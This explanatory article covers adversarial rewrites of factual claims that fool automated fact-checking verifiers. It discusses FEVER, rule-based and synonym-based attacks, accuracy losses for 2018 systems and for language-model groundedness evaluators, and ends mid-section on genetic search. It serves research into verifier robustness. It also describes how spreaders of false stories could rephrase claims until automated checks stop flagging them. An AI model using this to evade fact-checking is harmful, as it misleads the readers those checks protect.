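# Meaning-preserving rewrites that mislead automated claim verifiers

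## How claim verifiers work and what a meaning-preserving rewrite is

An automated claim verifier is a program that searches a collection of documents for evidence about a factual statement, then labels the statement as supported, refuted, or left undecided by that evidence. Researchers build these systems because false statements spread online faster than human fact-checkers can check them. A meaning-preserving rewrite is a new wording of a claim that is true in exactly the cases where the original is true, so a verifier should give both wordings the same label. Verifiers often fail to do so, and these failures help researchers find out how much a system relies on matching words and how much on meaning.

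*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides automated fact-checking into four stages: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict, and writing a justification. A rewritten claim can disrupt the two middle stages. Most studies of such attacks use the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset.

### Where the FEVER claims come from

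*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims, each of which annotators checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. An annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular pages and wrote single-sentence claims about the page's subject. Claims that merely simplified the source sentence would have been trivial to verify, so annotators could also draw on the opening sentences of the pages it linked to. For example, a sentence listing India's neighbours, combined with the opening of the page on China, gave the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

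The annotators then altered their own claims in six ways. They could rephrase a claim, negate it, replace part of it with something similar or with something dissimilar, make it more specific, or make it more general. In the guidelines' example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" is rephrased as "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom", negated by saying that he has never been there, and made more general by saying that he visited a country in the EU. FEVER has therefore contained human-written paraphrases from the start, so a verifier trained on it has been exposed to some changes in wording.

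In a separate task, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence labelled each claim SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO. For SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because the labels describe what Wikipedia shows. They also asked annotators to be cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The researchers checked 227 examples and found the label and evidence correct in 91.2 per cent, so a small part of any verifier's measured error comes from errors in the dataset.

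### One claim through the pipeline

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, use the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" as their running example. Wikipedia describes the film as "directed by Peter Yates and produced by Phillip D'Antoni", so the claim's label is REFUTED. The label follows from this sentence only if it names every director, since some films have two.

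A verifier starts with page retrieval, in which it has to find the right page among about 5.4 million. One common method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it occurs often in a page and less if it occurs in many pages. "Bullitt" is rare and "movie" is common, so "Bullitt" dominates the comparison between the claim and each page. Another method searches the claim for page titles. Both work well here because the claim contains the film's title.

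The next step is sentence selection, in which the system scores the sentences on the retrieved pages against the claim and usually keeps the best five. The sentence about Yates and D'Antoni should score very well because it contains seven of the claim's eight words, missing only "movie", for which Wikipedia has "film".

The verdict step then compares the selected sentences with the claim. It normally uses a natural language inference model, a neural network trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The heavy word overlap that made retrieval easy can cause a wrong verdict here. "Directed by" and "Phillip D'Antoni" both occur in the evidence, so a model that did little more than count shared words would tend to output SUPPORTED. To get the right answer, the model has to connect "directed" with Yates and "produced" with D'Antoni.

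Errors build up from step to step. Thorne and colleagues measured this on the simple system they published with FEVER. When they gave its verdict step the correct evidence (called oracle evidence), it labelled 80.82 per cent of claims correctly. When the system had to find its own evidence, the figure fell to 52.09 per cent, and only 32.57 per cent of claims received both the right label and the right evidence.

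### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

These results correspond to two measures. Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label, whatever evidence the system found. The FEVER score also requires the evidence. For claim $i$ out of $N$, let $y_i$ be the correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the system's label. Let $\mathcal{E}_i$ be the collection of evidence sets that annotators recorded, each sufficient by itself, and $\hat{E}_i$ the set of sentences that the system returned. Then

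$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\hat{y}_i = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \big(y_i = \text{NOT ENOUGH INFO} \ \text{ or } \ E \subseteq \hat{E}_i \text{ for some } E \in \mathcal{E}_i\big)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A system that answers REFUTED to the Bullitt claim but returns only a sentence about the film's car chase gets credit for label accuracy but none towards its FEVER score. An incomplete evidence set also earns no FEVER credit, which matters for the 16.82 per cent of claims that need several sentences together. The 2018 competition on the dataset capped the evidence at five sentences per claim, so a system could not score by returning whole pages.

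A system can answer NOT ENOUGH INFO without giving evidence. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a system that gives every claim this label scores one third on both measures, as Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. A verifier that defaults to NOT ENOUGH INFO whenever the wording is unfamiliar can therefore appear more robust than it is.

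### The systems that researchers attacked

Twenty-three teams entered the 2018 competition. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, later tested rewrites on the four best entries and two simpler baselines. Much of the evidence on the subject comes from tests of these six systems.

The winner, NSMN, matches keywords in the claim against page titles and selects sentences with a neural matching network. It then reaches a verdict by running a similar network on the claim and all the selected sentences joined together (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018, *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*). HexaF looks for page titles in the claim and ranks sentences by their position and by the words they share with the claim. It then labels the claim against each sentence separately and combines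 those labels with a small neural network (Yoneda, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018, *UCL Machine Reading Group*).

Enhanced ESIM, the system in *UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), sends the claim's noun phrases to Wikipedia's search engine and discards any page whose title contains a word missing from the claim. It then compares the claim with each of the five best sentences and pools the results, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The Transformer system in *Team Papelo* (Malon, 2019) retrieves pages with TF-IDF, adds pages whose titles match names in the claim, and classifies up to fifty sentences from each page one at a time. It returns SUPPORTED if any sentence supports the claim, REFUTED if some sentence refutes it and none supports it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO otherwise.

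Both baselines use TF-IDF to choose five pages and then five sentences. One passes the sentences to Decomposable Attention, a small network that aligns words in the claim with words in the evidence. The other uses ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), which also aligns words but first processes each text in order, so a word's representation depends on the words around it.

The table gives results from the 2018 competition as percentages. Evidence recall here is how often the system returned a complete set of evidence for a claim that needed it.

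| System | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSMN | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| HexaF | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Transformer | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| TF-IDF + Decomposable Attention | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

The ESIM baseline did not compete, but Thorne and colleagues list a FEVER score of 36.87 per cent for it. Four of the six systems use ESIM or a variant of it for their verdicts. Besides the baseline itself, HexaF uses ESIM, Enhanced ESIM extends it, and Nie and colleagues describe their network as a modification of it. When all four fail on the same rewrite, that is therefore weaker evidence about verifiers in general than four unrelated failures would be.

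### Entailment in both directions

In *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009) say that one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is also true. They describe paraphrasing as entailment in both directions, so a rewrite preserves the meaning of a claim when the two entail each other.

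The rewrite "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" passes this test. Nobody could accept one sentence and reject the other, so the rewrite keeps the original's label, REFUTED. Rules that change voice and word order produce many such rewrites.

The claim "Phillip D'Antoni worked on Bullitt" follows from the original, because a film's director works on the film. But a film's producer also works on it, so the sentence that refuted the original claim supports this one. "Phillip D'Antoni directed a movie" also follows from the original, and it is true because he directed *The Seven-Ups* in 1973. Both are one-way rewrites. A tester who copied the old REFUTED label onto either of them would mark a verifier wrong for answering correctly.

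Whether a one-way rewrite keeps the correct label depends on what that label is. Evidence that supports a claim also supports anything that follows from the claim, so a weaker rewrite of a SUPPORTED claim keeps its label. A rewrite of a REFUTED claim is sure to keep its label only if it implies the original claim, because then it must be false too. A rewrite of a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim is sure to keep its label only if the claim and the rewrite imply each other. Suppose a claim dates an event to 2001 and the evidence places it somewhere between 2000 and 2002. The evidence does not settle the claim, but it supports the weaker statement that the event happened between 1999 and 2003.

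| Relation between original and rewrite | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each implies the other | label stays | label stays | label stays |
| Only the original implies the rewrite | label stays | label may change | label may change |
| Only the rewrite implies the original | label may change | label stays | label may change |

Published attacks sometimes mix these cases. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a team that replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005" and also with "between 1999 and 2003". The first phrase picks out the same year, so the claim keeps its label, whatever that label is. The range is less specific, so the rewritten claim is sure to keep its label only if the original was SUPPORTED.

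Whether one sentence implies another also depends on conventions. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators ignore differences of tense that do not affect the meaning, so evidence that Frank Sinatra was a singer supports "Frank Sinatra is a musician". The guidelines also count a person who won five Academy Awards as having won three, which makes "won three" a one-way rewrite of "won five". Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis's definition includes the words "most likely", so it relies on a reader's judgement rather than formal proof. People therefore have to judge the rewrites, which is why careful studies report a correct rate alongside the damage an attack does.

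### Negation, added propositions and typing errors

Other changes to a claim, such as negation, test different abilities. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" differs from the original by one word but has the opposite label, SUPPORTED, so the verifier must change its answer rather than keep it as it would for a meaning-preserving rewrite. A system that gave the same label to every claim about Bullitt and D'Antoni would look perfectly stable under rewriting but fail on every negation, so good results on rewrites mean little unless the system can also tell a claim from its negation.

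An attacker can also add a proposition. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni and starring Steve McQueen" asserts more than the original and may need more evidence. In the FEVER2.0 competition, one team added clauses from linked Wikipedia pages, so that a verifier had to combine sentences from several places. *DeSePtion* (2020) reports average error rates of 88 per cent on SUPPORTED claims of this type and 93 per cent on REFUTED ones. These errors reflect difficulty in combining facts, so the rates are a poor measure of sensitivity to wording.

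Adding a tautology such as "and true is true" to a claim is a borderline case. The padded claim is logically equivalent to the original and meets the definition of a meaning-preserving rewrite. But the original words all stay in place, so the test measures whether a verifier can ignore irrelevant additions. Thorne and Vlachos add that such phrases are unlikely to occur in everyday language.

Typing errors usually leave the intended meaning clear to a human reader, but they can cause a verifier to make mistakes. Hanselowski and colleagues found that Enhanced ESIM discarded the page on the writer Homer Hickam when a claim spelled his name "Hickman", because one word of the page's title no longer appeared in the claim. Thorne and colleagues left character-level changes out of their tests because FEVER's rules reject claims with spelling mistakes, and claims that break the task's rules are invalid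 even if they fool the verifier.

### Why only the claim changes, and who would change it

In all the FEVER examples above, the attacker edits the claim and leaves Wikipedia unchanged. Researchers do this mainly to save work. A new claim needs new evidence, and Thorne and colleagues call automatic searching for evidence "rather error-prone". People find it hard too. FEVER's ordinary annotators found only 72.36 per cent of the evidence that expert annotators found without a suggested time limit. A meaning-preserving rewrite avoids the search because the original evidence and label still apply to the new wording.

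Keeping the evidence fixed also means that when the same system gives a rewritten claim a different label, the change can only come from the wording. The inherited evidence list has gaps, though. When Thorne and colleagues examined 961 failures of their baseline, they found that in 21.85 per cent the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. If a rewrite leads a verifier to retrieve a different but adequate sentence, the FEVER score can wrongly record a failure, so label accuracy is the safer measure.

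Attackers outside the laboratory can also tamper with the evidence that a verifier uses. Liu and colleagues count 13 published attacks that alter the evidence or plant false documents, and 38 that alter or generate claims. Rewording a claim takes less access than tampering with evidence, because the attacker only needs to be able to write a post, not to get text into the collection that the verifier searches. Somebody spreading a false story on a platform with automated checks could try different phrasings until the warning disappears, without knowing how the checker works. Liu and colleagues see the risk growing as platforms rely more on automation, and they cite Meta's decision to end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers and use notes from users instead. The problem can also arise without an attacker, since people who repeat a rumour rarely repeat it word for word.

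The 2018 designs were also used outside the competition. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019) presents a fact-checking platform that takes its verdict method from HexaF and trains it on FEVER, so a weakness found in HexaF is a reason to test that platform too. More recent verifiers are still vulnerable to attack. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), the standard attacks used for comparison lowered the accuracy of three verifiers on FEVER by up to 10 points.

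Researchers attack verifiers to find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and to find faults in the training data. Thorne and Vlachos wanted to know whether the systems understood language or relied on accidental patterns in the claims annotators had written. The FEVER2.0 competition organised such attacks into three rounds. "Builders" submitted verifiers, "breakers" submitted up to 1,000 claims designed to fool them, and "fixers" received half of those claims to help them repair the systems. The only team to enter the last round raised its verifier's FEVER score on the ordinary test set from 67.08 to 68.80 per cent, and the verifier also did better on the breakers' claims.

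## Rules that change voice and word order

The easiest way to produce rewrites in bulk is to write a rule once and have a program apply it to every claim that fits. In March 2019, Thorne and Vlachos built a set of such rules as a sample attack for the FEVER2.0 competition. The rules treat a claim as a string of characters, cut it into pieces and rearrange them. Because the program does not analyse grammar, it can rewrite thousands of claims quickly, but it also applies the rules to sentences they were not written for.

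### From frequent word pairs to rewriting rules

Thorne and Vlachos suspected that FEVER's annotators had fallen into the habit of using a small stock of sentence patterns, so they counted the pairs of adjacent words in the training claims. The most frequent pairs included "is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in". A rewrite that avoids these patterns states the same kind of fact in wording that is unfamiliar to a verifier trained on these claims.

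For each frequent pattern, they wrote a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of character strings. The expression for "is a" is `(.+) is a (.+)`, where `.+` matches any run of one or more characters and the brackets save the matched text. Each rule pairs an expression with a template, a new sentence with gaps for the saved text. The template for "is a" is "There exists a Y called X", where X is the text before "is a" and Y is the text after it.

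Applied to the claim about the film *Bullitt*, the rule works as follows:

1. The program searches "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" for the words "is a" and finds them.
2. It stores "Bullitt" as X and "movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" as Y.
3. It copies both into the template, which gives "There exists a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt".
4. It gives the new sentence the old label, REFUTED, and the old evidence.

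Another rule turns claims of the form "X was directed by Y" into "Y is the director of X", which moves the director to the front and replaces the passive verb with a noun. For example, "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" becomes "Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt". Other rules change active sentences to passive or add a pronoun, as in "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt".

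Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules, of which 23 preserve the claim's meaning, 19 apply a simple negation, and 23 combine a negation with a change of structure. They ran the rules on a development set of 9,999 claims. The rules matched 2,708 of these and produced 29,495 new claims, about eleven for each match. Almost three quarters of the development claims matched no rule, so the results describe how verifiers handle rewordings of FEVER's most formulaic claims.

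### How closely the templates keep the meaning

Thorne and Vlachos describe the 23 rules as preserving entailment "within the definition of the FEVER shared task". The qualification matters because neither of the two templates above always produces an exact equivalent of the original.

Rewriting "X is a Y" as "There exists a Y called X" can turn a false claim into a true one, because the original is about one particular person or thing, while the rewrite is true if any Y has that name. For example, "Michael Jordan is a computer scientist" is false when written about the basketball player, but "There exists a computer scientist called Michael Jordan" is true because a well-known machine learning researcher has the same name. The original implies the rewrite but not the other way round, so a REFUTED label may no longer be right.

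The director template can fail the other way. "The Matrix was directed by Lana Wachowski" is true, but "Lana Wachowski is the director of The Matrix" suggests that she directed it alone, when she directed it with her sister. A strict reader would accept the first sentence and reject the second, so a SUPPORTED label may no longer be correct after the rewrite. Such cases are probably uncommon in FEVER, since annotators wrote about the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages and most films have one director. Still, a rule can preserve the meaning of thousands of claims and turn a few into one-way rewrites.

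### Accuracy before and after the meaning-preserving rules

The main result of the March 2019 report is that the six complete systems lost between 11.32 and 29.16 points of label accuracy. Those figures pool all 65 rules, including the 42 that negate the claim. Pooling makes a large difference for some configurations. When Thorne and Vlachos gave the Decomposable Attention network the correct evidence, it lost 19.88 points on the pooled claims, compared with 11.89 on the meaning-preserving ones and 32.06 and 39.65 on the two kinds of negation.

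The table gives the results for the meaning-preserving rules alone, in per cent. "Before" refers to the original claims that matched a rule and "after" to their rewrites. In the two rows marked "oracle", the network received the correct evidence, so its FEVER score equals its accuracy.

| Configuration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | FEVER score before | FEVER score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
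| Oracle + Decomposable Attention | 88.69 | 76.80 | 11.89 | 88.69 | 76.80 |
| Oracle + ESIM | 88.27 | 72.11 | 16.16 | 88.27 | 72.11 |
| TF-IDF + Decomposable Attention | 52.42 | 43.89 | 8.53 | 27.63 | 20.11 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 52.50 | 43.52 | 8.98 | 33.61 | 22.91 |
| NSMN | 71.91 | 51.19 | 20.72 | 68.69 | 48.21 |
| HexaF | 78.24 | 56.75 | 21.49 | 72.32 | 50.25 |
| Enhanced ESIM | 68.60 | 40.32 | 28.28 | 64.85 | 35.40 |
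| Transformer | 74.00 | 58.61 | 15.39 | 71.99 | 57.21 |

Every configuration did worse on the rewrites. The two baselines' accuracy fell by the fewest percentage points, partly because they were already wrong on almost half of the original claims. Their accuracy also fell less in proportion to where it started. The Decomposable Attention baseline's accuracy fell by about a sixth, NSMN's by more than a quarter and Enhanced ESIM's by two fifths. Enhanced ESIM started 16 points ahead of the two baselines but labelled fewer of the rewritten claims correctly than either.

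Thorne and Vlachos found that Enhanced ESIM mostly predicted SUPPORTED. A system with this bias gets a rewritten REFUTED claim wrong even when it has the right evidence. Enhanced ESIM's results on negations fit this explanation. It lost only 14.57 points on simple negations, about half its loss on meaning-preserving rewrites, whereas all the other configurations lost more on simple negations. Negating a REFUTED claim produces a SUPPORTED one, which a system that favours SUPPORTED will often label correctly by default.

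The Transformer system lost the least accuracy of the four top entries on the meaning-preserving rewrites, but this is weak evidence that it interpreted them better than NSMN or HexaF did. It labelled most rewrites NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is the correct label for some of the meaning-preserving ones. The rules that combine negation with restructuring produced only SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so that label was always wrong there, and the system's accuracy fell from 69.27 to 30.02 per cent.

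Some of HexaF's 21-point loss may have occurred because the rewrites changed the exact sentences it had been trained on. Its developers had added development data to its training set, and Thorne and Vlachos made their rewrites from the same data, so the training set included some of the original claims and their labels. HexaF's accuracy before rewriting was 78.24 per cent, well above the 67.62 per cent it reached on the competition's hidden test set.

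Even so, the losses are too large and too widespread to be an accident of one system. The rewrites also did more than make the evidence harder to find, since the two networks in the oracle rows were given the right sentences and still lost 12 and 16 points.

Each row of the table pools 23 rules, with no separate figure for the passive voice or for "There exists", so the table cannot show which change of structure did the damage. The test is also narrower than the number of rewritten claims suggests, because a thousand claims built from one template mostly show how a verifier reacts to that template. Some of the loss may come from small changes of vocabulary rather than word order. "There exists a Y called X" adds the words "exists" and "called", and the director rule replaces "directed", a word that Wikipedia's sentences about films often contain, with "director".

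### How the rules misfire

A regular expression matches any sentence with the right words in it, whatever their grammatical role. In a later version of the attack with 61 rules, 19 of them meaning-preserving, Thorne and colleagues found that most faulty claims came from rules that matched sentences their writers had not foreseen. The claim "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" contains "is a", so the program stored "Chinatown's producer" as X and "Gemini" as Y, and produced "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". The template only makes sense if X is a name, but here it is a description of a person. The rule would have skipped the claim if it had first checked for a name.

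Rules caused similar errors when they copied words such as "a" and "the" into the wrong place. For example, "A tiger is a mammal" would become "There exists a mammal called A tiger", which is ungrammatical and changes a statement about all tigers into one about something named "A tiger".

To measure how often this happens, Thorne and Vlachos drew 1,000 rewritten claims from a separate test set and inspected 300 of them. They found 30 faulty claims:

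- 21 used "it" for a person. The template that produced "it is called Bullitt" works for a film, but it turns "Frank Sinatra is a musician" into "There is a musician, it is called Frank Sinatra".
- 8 came from originals with more complicated language than the rules allowed for.
- 1 came from an original that was itself ungrammatical.

Faults of this kind could inflate the losses in the table, since mislabelling a nonsensical claim does not reveal a weakness in the verifier. The 300 inspected claims included negations, but about 60 per cent of the full sample came from the meaning-preserving rules, so roughly 180 of the inspected claims were probably meaning-preserving. If all 30 faults fell among these 180 and the systems got every faulty claim wrong, faults would account for at most about 17 points of loss. NSMN, HexaF and Enhanced ESIM all lost more than that.

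These faults probably contribute much less than that. Readers can easily understand "There is a musician, it is called Frank Sinatra", and the sentence keeps its original label. If only the nine faults that don't involve pronouns damaged the meaning, they would account for about five points at most, less than any loss in the table. The pronoun errors still matter, because a verifier that fails on them is failing on bad English, which is a different weakness from failing on a new word order. Changing "it" to "he" or "she" would have removed more than two thirds of the faults.

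The fault rate also depends on who checks the claims. Thorne and colleagues report that the FEVER2.0 organisers later inspected claims from a version of the same rules and accepted 82.33 per cent of them. The figure in the March 2019 inspection was 90 per cent. Both figures cover negated claims as well as meaning-preserving rewrites.

### Sentence structure and language-model verifiers

The 2018 systems were trained largely on FEVER's own claims, so unfamiliar sentence patterns could easily mislead them. Large language models are trained on far more varied text. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) tested several of them as groundedness evaluators, which decide whether given evidence supports or refutes a claim. This is the verdict step alone, without the NOT ENOUGH INFO label, so guessing would be right about half the time.

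Instead of matching strings, they used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that draws a sentence as a graph linking each action to the people and things involved in it. The language model GPT-4o first converted a claim into such a graph, then edited the graph according to an instruction, and finally wrote a new sentence from the result. Most of their edits add information, hedge the claim or negate it. Only two change the sentence's structure and are meant to leave its content alone:

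- Structure reversal reads a link in the graph from the other end, so that the person or thing performing an action becomes the head of the phrase. In their example, "Scandal is a band from Korea" becomes "There exists a Korean band called Scandal", which is almost exactly what the "is a" rule of 2019 would produce.
- Focus shift puts a different part of the claim at the centre. "Moscovium does not exist naturally" becomes "There is not a natural element that goes by the name of Moscovium".

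Dhole and colleagues applied each edit to 20 claims that the FEVER2.0 breakers had designed to fool verifiers, then corrected the results by hand. GPT-4o correctly labelled 19 of the 20 structure reversals and 18 of the 20 focus shifts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini got 17 and 15, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 16 of each. With so few claims, each answer changes the score by five percentage points. The scores are high, but they do not show how much the new structure lowered accuracy, because Dhole and colleagues do not separately report scores for the original 20 claims.

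They also built larger sets automatically from FEVER2.0 claims and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Source of claims | Model | Original claims | Structure reversal | Focus shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER2.0 | GPT-4o | 83.3 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| FEVER2.0 | GPT-4o-mini | 82.1 | 73.1 | 83.1 |
| FEVER2.0 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 63.5 | 74.6 |
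| AVeriTeC | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| AVeriTeC | GPT-4o-mini | 78.6 | 77.3 | 71.6 |
| AVeriTeC | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.8 | 78.1 | 73.6 |

On the FEVER2.0 claims, structure reversal seems to lower scores by 9 to 14 points, while focus shift seems not to lower them. On AVeriTeC, focus shift lowers all three models' scores by 5 to 7 points, while structure reversal lowers only GPT-4o's. If either construction were hard for language models in general, it should lower scores on both sets.

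Chance could produce much of this pattern. The FEVER2.0 comparison sets 78 original claims against 52 structure reversals. GPT-4o's observed gap is 14 points, but with samples this small the true gap could be anything from zero to almost 30. The two groups also contain different claims, because the researchers discarded rewrites that failed an automatic check. Dhole and colleagues say this check required the original and the rewrite to entail each other, but under the instruction they printed, GPT-4o judges only whether the two contradict each other. "Bullitt is a film" does not contradict "Bullitt is a thriller", but it does not imply it either. Some rewrites in the larger sets may therefore have changed the claim's meaning. However, people who checked 24 rewrites meant to keep their label agreed with 23 of the labels.

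Training on rewrites did not clearly help with these two edits either. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on ordinary FEVER2.0 claims and another on the same claims plus rewrites. On the larger FEVER2.0 set, the copy trained with rewrites scored 82.7 per cent on structure reversals, against 84.6 for the other copy, and 84.7 per cent on focus shifts, against 88.1. It did better on average across all the edits because of gains on other kinds of edit.

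A much larger test, on question answering instead of claim verification, found small losses from changes of structure. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, gave 23 language models questions in their original form and after a change of voice or word order. Their method addresses the weakness behind the Chinatown error. A parser identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence, and the program attempts a change only if the grammar allows it. To be made passive, for example, a sentence must have a direct object, a subject other than "it", and a main verb other than "have". A language model then writes the new version. In one exam item, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?"

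On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 points, about a fifth of the drop for the same models when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. No model lost more than 2.4 points. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage, the average drop was 2.72 points on a measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. SQuAD is closer to claim verification because the model must connect one piece of text with another. Larger models tended to lose less on SQuAD but more on MMLU.

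These losses are far smaller than the 8.5 to 28.3 points reported in 2019. The models are stronger, but Kostić and colleagues also used cleaner rewrites and a different task. Unlike Thorne and Vlachos, they did not design their rules to avoid the patterns most common in a model's training data. Comparing the two sets of results therefore does not show how much verifiers have improved.

Sentence structure can still influence a language model's judgement when no evidence settles the matter. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four fairly small open models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. They then reworded each statement in four ways that keep its meaning. One version used the passive voice. Two used clefts, which split a sentence to stress one part, as in "It is the vaccination certificate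 that organizers of events should be able to request". The fourth replaced a verb with a longer phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request".

The smaller of two Gemma models shifted its answers by an average of 0.63 to 1.23 points on the scale, depending on the type of rewording, and the larger by 0.53 to 0.92. Asking the smaller model the same question repeatedly produced differences of only 0.24 to 0.42 points, so random variation does not explain the shifts. But an opinion about vaccination certificates has no correct label, whereas a verifier with clear evidence has much less room to change its answer. A one-point shift, such as from "agree" to "slightly agree", also need not change which side the model takes.

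## Replacing words with synonyms

Replacing words tends to do more damage than rearranging them, as Kostić and colleagues found with exam questions. In claim verification, a synonym can remove a word that the claim shares with its evidence. For example, changing "directed" to "helmed" in "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" removes a word that occurs in the Wikipedia sentence refuting the claim. A synonym can also add a shared word, as when "film" replaces "movie" in this claim.

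A program that swaps synonyms has to choose a substitute for each word it replaces, unlike a template, which fixes the new wording in advance. The attacks on FEVER verifiers differ mainly in how they choose these substitutes.

### WordNet swaps and back-translation

Thorne and colleagues took their substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets, one for each meaning. Their program replaced a claim's nouns and adjectives with words from any set they belonged to, so it could pick a synonym for the wrong meaning.

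WordNet lists words in their dictionary form, so a swap can leave a singular noun where the claim needs a plural. To repair the grammar, the program translated each altered claim into another language and back into English, using a translation model from *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). For example, "McQueen starred in several picture" might become "McQueen starred in several films". Translation can also change words that the program had left alone, so the errors that follow are not all due to synonyms.

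The program then scored each rewrite. If $x$ is the original claim and $x''$ the version that came back from translation, the score is

$$\frac{P(x'' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model would turn the original claim into this rewrite by translating it out of English and back. The denominator is the probability that the same process would return the original unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues divide by it because the raw probabilities for different sentences are not comparable. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, they share the probability and each gets little, whereas a sentence's only good paraphrase may get a lot. For example, a rewrite with a probability of 0.01 scores 0.5 if its original has a probability of 0.02, and so does a rewrite with a probability of 0.001 if its original has 0.002.

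Ribeiro and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of a closer paraphrase, up to a maximum of 1. Thorne and colleagues found that rewrites with low scores no longer represented the meaning of the original, while some with very high scores were nonsense that repeated the same words, to which the translation model had wrongly assigned an extremely high probability. They therefore ranked all the rewrites by score and discarded the top and bottom quarters. This filter is crude because it removes half of the rewrites however good they are, and it can still keep a rewrite that uses a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

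The attack produced 14,046 claims, and Thorne and colleagues tested a sample of 1,000 on six systems drawn from the 2018 competition and its baselines. The Transformer system had the highest FEVER score, 44.24 per cent. NSMN scored 39.44 and HexaF 35.64, about 25 and 27 points below their competition results. The six systems' average error, which Thorne and colleagues call raw potency, was 65.64 per cent, compared with 44.79 on unmodified claims. But only 34 per cent of the rewrites they inspected were correct, so the invalid ones could account for all of these errors.

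### Word vectors that separate synonyms from antonyms

An attack can also find substitutes using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes them from large amounts of text, giving similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with either word would reverse the claim's meaning while keeping its old label.

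Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, correct this by moving the vectors after training. They took 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from existing databases. Let $d(u,w)$ be the distance between two words in the original vectors, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and let $d'(u,w)$ be the distance after the adjustment. The program looks for new vectors that make the following cost as small as possible:

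$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max\big(0,\,1-d'(u,w)\big)\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in S} d'(u,w)\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in N}\max\big(0,\,d'(u,w)-d(u,w)\big)$$

The first sum pushes each antonym pair in $A$ apart until the two vectors are at right angles. The second pulls the synonym pairs in $S$ together. The third penalises moving apart any pair in $N$, the pairs that were close in the original vectors, to preserve what those vectors had captured about other words.

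After the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "overpriced" adds a criticism and "afford" is a verb. The neighbours of "British" now include "London" and "BBC", neither of which is a synonym. The method removes antonyms far more reliably than it removes words that are merely related.

### Genetic search for damaging substitutes

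*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used the adjusted vectors in a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the better ones. The attacker does not need to know how the target model works, but must be able to submit sentences and see the probability the model assigns to each label.

The basic operation changes one word:

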